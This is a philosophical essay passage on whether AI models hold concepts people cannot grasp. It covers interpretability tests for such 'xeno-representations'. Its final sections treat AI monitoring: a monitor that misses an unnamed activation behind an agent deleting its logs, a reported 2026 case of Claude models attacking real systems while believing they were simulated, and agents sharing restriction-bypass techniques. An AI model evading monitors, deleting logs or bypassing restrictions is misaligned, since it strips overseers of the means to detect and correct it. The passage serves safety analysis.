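Unfamiliar kinds of expression are a more serious possibility. Eklund mentions a language, devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo, whose symbols are all of one type. A string of symbols singles out a set of possible situations, much as coordinates single out a place, and no symbol names an object or ascribes a property. If a model thought this way, and people could not acquire the mental abilities it used, they might be unable in principle to grasp some of its thoughts. But people may be able to learn an alien language, as the explorer in Eklund's story does. The strings may also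 be just an unusual notation for ordinary contents, since we can say in English which situations they single out.

Contents without truth conditions have familiar examples. "Ouch" expresses pain and is neither true nor false, and some philosophers think moral statements express attitudes in a similar way. Eklund would find a language truly alien if its sentences described the world but still had no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could communicate to some extent with a system whose contents they lacked, by finding contents of their own that play a similar role. "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. Similarly, someone could report that a chatbot's output assigns rain at least twice the probability of snow. The report is true or false even if what the chatbot expressed is not.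 In Eklund's terms, the report describes the content without presenting it, so people might be able to say a good deal about such contents even if they could not think them.

### Reasons for and against expecting them in AI

Eklund's main reason for connecting alien structure with AI comes from the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who defends Chomsky's view that people learn languages with the help of innate structures specific to language. Neural networks use general learning methods instead. If Dupre is right about this difference, a chatbot might produce the same sentences as a person without giving them the same structure, and its English would be alien though it looked familiar. A language that AI systems developed for themselves would be even less likely to resemble ours.

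Eklund presents this as speculation and raises several doubts about it. A general learner may well learn English with the structure that English has. We can also explain the grammatical rules that chatbots' sentences follow by sorting words into kinds, as we do for human speakers. The argument works best if the way a system processes a sentence determines the sentence's structure, a view that Eklund considers shaky. Some researchers reject Chomsky's premise. AI systems may also have no contents at all, if we talk as though they mean things merely because it is convenient.

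Experiments with codes that AI systems develop do not settle the question. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which agents that trained together on a shared task developed signals that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Signals can be hard to interpret simply because they are arbitrary. If the agents use 17 for a red square and 4 for a blue one, people could not guess the code but could use it if they had a list of what each number means.

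### The model's distinctions and ours

In a September 2026 paper, Pierucci and colleagues ask about distinctions inside a model, whatever the structure of its sentences. They use M for the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have, such as refusal or location. The rest of M, written M \ H, is the set of xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model lacks are outside M.

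H can grow or shrink because it depends on what concepts people have. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had concepts about hunting that nobody now understands. If a grandmaster learned an idea from AlphaZero and could discuss it with others, the idea moved from the remainder into H. So people may still be able to learn a distinction that is now in the remainder.

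Pierucci and colleagues do not always distinguish these two claims. They introduce xeno-representations as more than ideas that people would understand once they heard them, but their definition requires only that no adequate human concept is available. One of their examples, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share some feature of their spelling. They say people could describe it completely, which by their definition would put it in H.

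Their distinction between designation and semantic interpretation resembles one that Cappelen and Dever draw with the invented word "gloobish". Suppose people define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". They now have a word, but they learn no more from it than they did from "Omega". They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, just as a child who learns "elm" from a botanist ends up talking about elms and not about botanists. Cappelen and Dever think this is much harder. The child defers to the botanist as someone who knows about trees, and it is unclear whether anyone can defer in that way to a system that may know nothing.

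### Putting a candidate through the tests

Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers look for three signs of a xeno-representation:

1. They can find the same internal structure again and again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to say what it stands for give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself is stable.

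One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. Suppose researchers find this feature as a direction in one layer of a model and call it F. (The figures that follow are invented.)

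They first collect new examples in each domain and reword them. F still responds, and the promise is always closer to the legal exception than to the cadence. If they used a probe to find F, they also need to check that the probe has not just memorised particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard control, in which researchers give words random labels and test whether the probe can learn those too. If the probe does equally well on random labels, its success is not evidence about the model's concepts.

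Next they push the activations along F while the model reviews contracts. The model revises its first reading in 60 of 100 reviews, compared with 12 without the push and 15 with an equally large push in a random direction, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. They also remove F by setting it to its usual value for similar contracts rather than to zero, which might be an unusual state. They run these tests on fresh data because, out of a thousand directions, a few will seem to work by luck. These tests can eliminate many candidates. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that features that looked important from correlations were only partly causal, and that the most selective ones often mattered less than others.

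Finally, several people and several models read the examples and suggest labels such as "broken expectation", "exception" and "reversal". The researchers test each label by using it to predict which new passages will activate F. "Broken expectation" gives the right prediction for 65 passages out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. No other label does better, so F now shows all three signs.

But suppose someone suggests "a later element changes what an earlier element counts as", and this is right for 95 out of 100 passages. F would turn out to belong to H, and people would just have lacked the right description. The third sign shows only that people have failed to label something, which can happen for many reasons.

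One reason is that a direction may mix familiar concepts. Suppose a model represents French text as (1, 0) and legal text as (0, 1), and researchers isolate the direction (1, 1). A French contract scores 2 on it, a French novel and an English contract each score 1, and an English novel scores 0. Anyone who looks only at the highest scores will call the direction "French law" and be puzzled that a French novel also scores above 0. The direction would pass all three tests, because it is stable, pushing along it changes what the model writes, and no simple label fits it, even though it consists of two ordinary concepts.

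The labelling tools may also be poor, or the right description may be too long for anyone to try. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many features found by sparse autoencoders do not fit neatly into human categories. We would expect this if models had xeno-representations, but also if autoencoders often divided familiar concepts in awkward places.

Nobody has reported a confirmed xeno-representation. Pierucci and colleagues describe all their examples as hypothetical, and some would not be very impressive even if they were real. One example is whatever lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents these as (4, 0) and (0, 2), the halfway point is (2, 1), but any two vectors have a halfway point. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that it matters only if the model does something systematic with it. The nearest real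 case may be "lack", the word that made Gemma's answers shorter. It is an odd word to have that effect, but people have no trouble understanding what a shorter answer is.

### Searching with a list of human concepts

Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers have mostly looked with methods that start from human labels. *From Stories to Features* (2026), a recent large-scale example, started with a list of 1,036 pairs of concepts and their opposites, generated stories that contrasted them, and used the stories to find a direction for each concept. The directions detected their concepts in ordinary chats and could steer six models. But this method could not have found a concept that was not on the list, and the paper warns against treating the directions as a complete account. Definitions can introduce the same bias. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines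 a feature as a structure associated with a concept, so a structure with no associated concept would not count as a feature.

This is a good criticism of any argument that models contain only human concepts because those are the ones researchers keep finding. A search that can find only named concepts would give the same results whether or not there were others. For the same reason, the search's bias is not evidence that models contain unnamed concepts.

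Another reason to expect models to share our concepts is that they learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap, but they see no reason why it should be complete. Braun also notes that training on human text does not guarantee familiar concepts, and adds that which concepts are familiar differs between cultures.

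The distinctions a model uses probably overlap only partly with those people can grasp, because people leave patterns in what they make without noticing them. Freiesleben cites evidence that image classifiers use textures that help predict what a picture shows but that people do not use, even though people took the pictures. A language model could similarly learn regularities in human writing that no writer has a concept of. Training on human text is also a weaker reason to expect shared concepts when training rewards something else. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, agents started out communicating in human language but drifted away from it once they were rewarded only for completing a task.

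None of this shows that people could not learn the new distinctions. A texture that nobody notices may still be easy to measure and describe. Similarly, neural networks have found notes, syllables and phrases in canary song without human labels. Biologists can study such units long before they know what the units do, and not knowing yet is no reason to think they can't find out.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that a more advanced system would differ from us most in its theoretical concepts, such as those of physics. People themselves keep replacing these concepts, and physics has changed completely since the ancient Greeks. The concept of a dog has changed little in that time. A more advanced system's concept of a dog may also stay close to ours, because it may have no better way of recognising dogs than by the features people use.

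Mathematics provides a partial test. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's problem about points one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked and analysed its argument. So people could follow the proof of at least one new result by an AI system. But a proof need not show which distinctions the model used to find it. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language even if nobody understands it, so people may sometimes come to know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

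### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a complete explanation of a large language model is impossible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes what it does with every input.
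3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied "if–then" rules written by specialists.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules exists, and the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that rules cannot capture.

Step 4 is true of the expert systems that people built, which contained rules that specialists could state in interviews, but other sets of rules may be stronger. A model's weights and code are also a set of rules, and each step is simple arithmetic that anyone can read. If these rules count as human-readable, step 4 is false. If they don't count because there are too many of them, the argument shows at most that no short set of rules can do everything a language model does, which would be a practical limit.

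Cheng rejects this reading and says the obstacle is one of principle. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook named Ding cuts up an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the last cut and much else, and these all depend on one another. Cheng argues that separate rules cannot capture variables that are continuously linked in this way. But the planets' paths are linked in this way too, since each planet pulls on all the others. A few equations describe their motion, and a computer working in small separate steps can predict their positions very accurately. Language models also run on digital computers in separate steps.

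Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that models could not explain themselves. The theorem is about which arithmetical statements a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a program from printing its own code, and Gödel's proof depends on the fact that arithmetic can describe its own formulas.

Even if no set of rules covered everything a model does, what the rules missed might not be the valuable part. For example, they might explain how a model translates a sentence but fail to predict which of two synonyms it will choose. Cheng has good reason to doubt that anyone will write a readable manual that can replace a language model, but this is little evidence that models use concepts people cannot grasp.

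### Understanding as something people do together

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) is similarly pessimistic about complete explanation, drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. A rule for using the word "cat" does not include instructions for applying it. We could add a second rule for applying the first, but then we would need a third. People learn the word from examples and correction, then use it correctly without being able to state a rule that settles every case. Demichelis thinks neural networks are in a similar position, because we train them with examples when we cannot supply the rules.

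An explanation also has to leave something out. Demichelis recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as their empire and later generations find it useless. Likewise, a copy of a model would be useless as an explanation of it. Whether a shorter account succeeds depends on its audience, and the only way to find out is to discuss it with them and see what they understand. Demichelis notes that the developers of two popular tools for explaining AI decisions relied on human judgement to evaluate the tools.

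A person would grasp a model's distinction if they could apply it to new cases much as the model does, notice mistakes, and teach it to someone else, even if they couldn't define it. People who could do this with F would grasp it even if every label they proposed was poor. Researchers therefore cannot show that a distinction is beyond people just by collecting bad labels. They would also have to give people many examples with feedback and find no improvement, and even then more practice might have helped.

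Demichelis goes too far in saying that it makes no sense to ask how a particular neuron influences a decision. Researchers can change the neuron and see how the decision changes. Demichelis's own example is a classifier that treated snow as a sign of wolves because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Tools that measure which parts of a picture affect the answer can reveal such a mistake without giving a complete rule for "wolf".

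### Monitoring a state that has no name

A monitor that relies on named categories could miss a distinction whether it is beyond human thought or only lacks a name, so the difference may matter little to the people who run the model. Suppose a monitor measures deception along (1, 0, 0) and power seeking along (0, 1, 0), and an agent's decision to delete its logs depends on the third number in its activations. If the activations change from (0.1, 0.2, 0) to (0.1, 0.2, 5), neither reading changes. The monitor can also raise false alarms. *From Stories to Features* warns that a high reading may come from a nearby direction that stands for something else.

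Operators could watch the third number without knowing what it stands for. They might find that the agent deletes its logs in 30 of 100 runs when the number is above 4, and in 1 of 100 when it is lower. They could then pause the agent whenever the number passes 4, or keep the number low and see whether the deletions stop. Pierucci and colleagues recommend this kind of work in addition to ordinary safety tests. Someone must still be able to recognise the bad outcome, though. People can describe the deletion of logs without understanding its cause, but if they also lacked a concept for the harm, they would not know what to predict.

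Suppose the operators keep the number low and the agent deletes nothing in 1,000 tests. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the operators can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which would still allow nearly 3,000 deletions in a million runs. If real use differs from the tests, that bound may be of little use. Operators who know that a state represents "nobody is watching" can guess which new situations will trigger it and test those, but knowing only its coordinates gives them no such guide. Suppressing the state may also fail if the model has another route to the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly notes that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others.

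These problems also arise with familiar concepts. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error let them reach other organisations' real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic then warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues describe the case and say that it is not evidence of a xeno-representation. People understand the idea of being in a simulation, but the investigators still could not be sure what the model represented. For now, ordinary concepts that are hard to detect seem a more pressing problem for monitoring than concepts nobody could grasp.

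Cheng recommends relying less on a model's intentions and more on limits to what it can do, such as which files it can open. This advice does not depend on the argument about expert systems, because an agent with no access to its logs cannot delete them, whatever it represents. But the limits work only if agents cannot get around them, and agents may look for ways to do so. Pierucci and colleagues mention an investigation of a public wiki where AI agents left about 18,000 posts, some of them describing techniques for bypassing restrictions.
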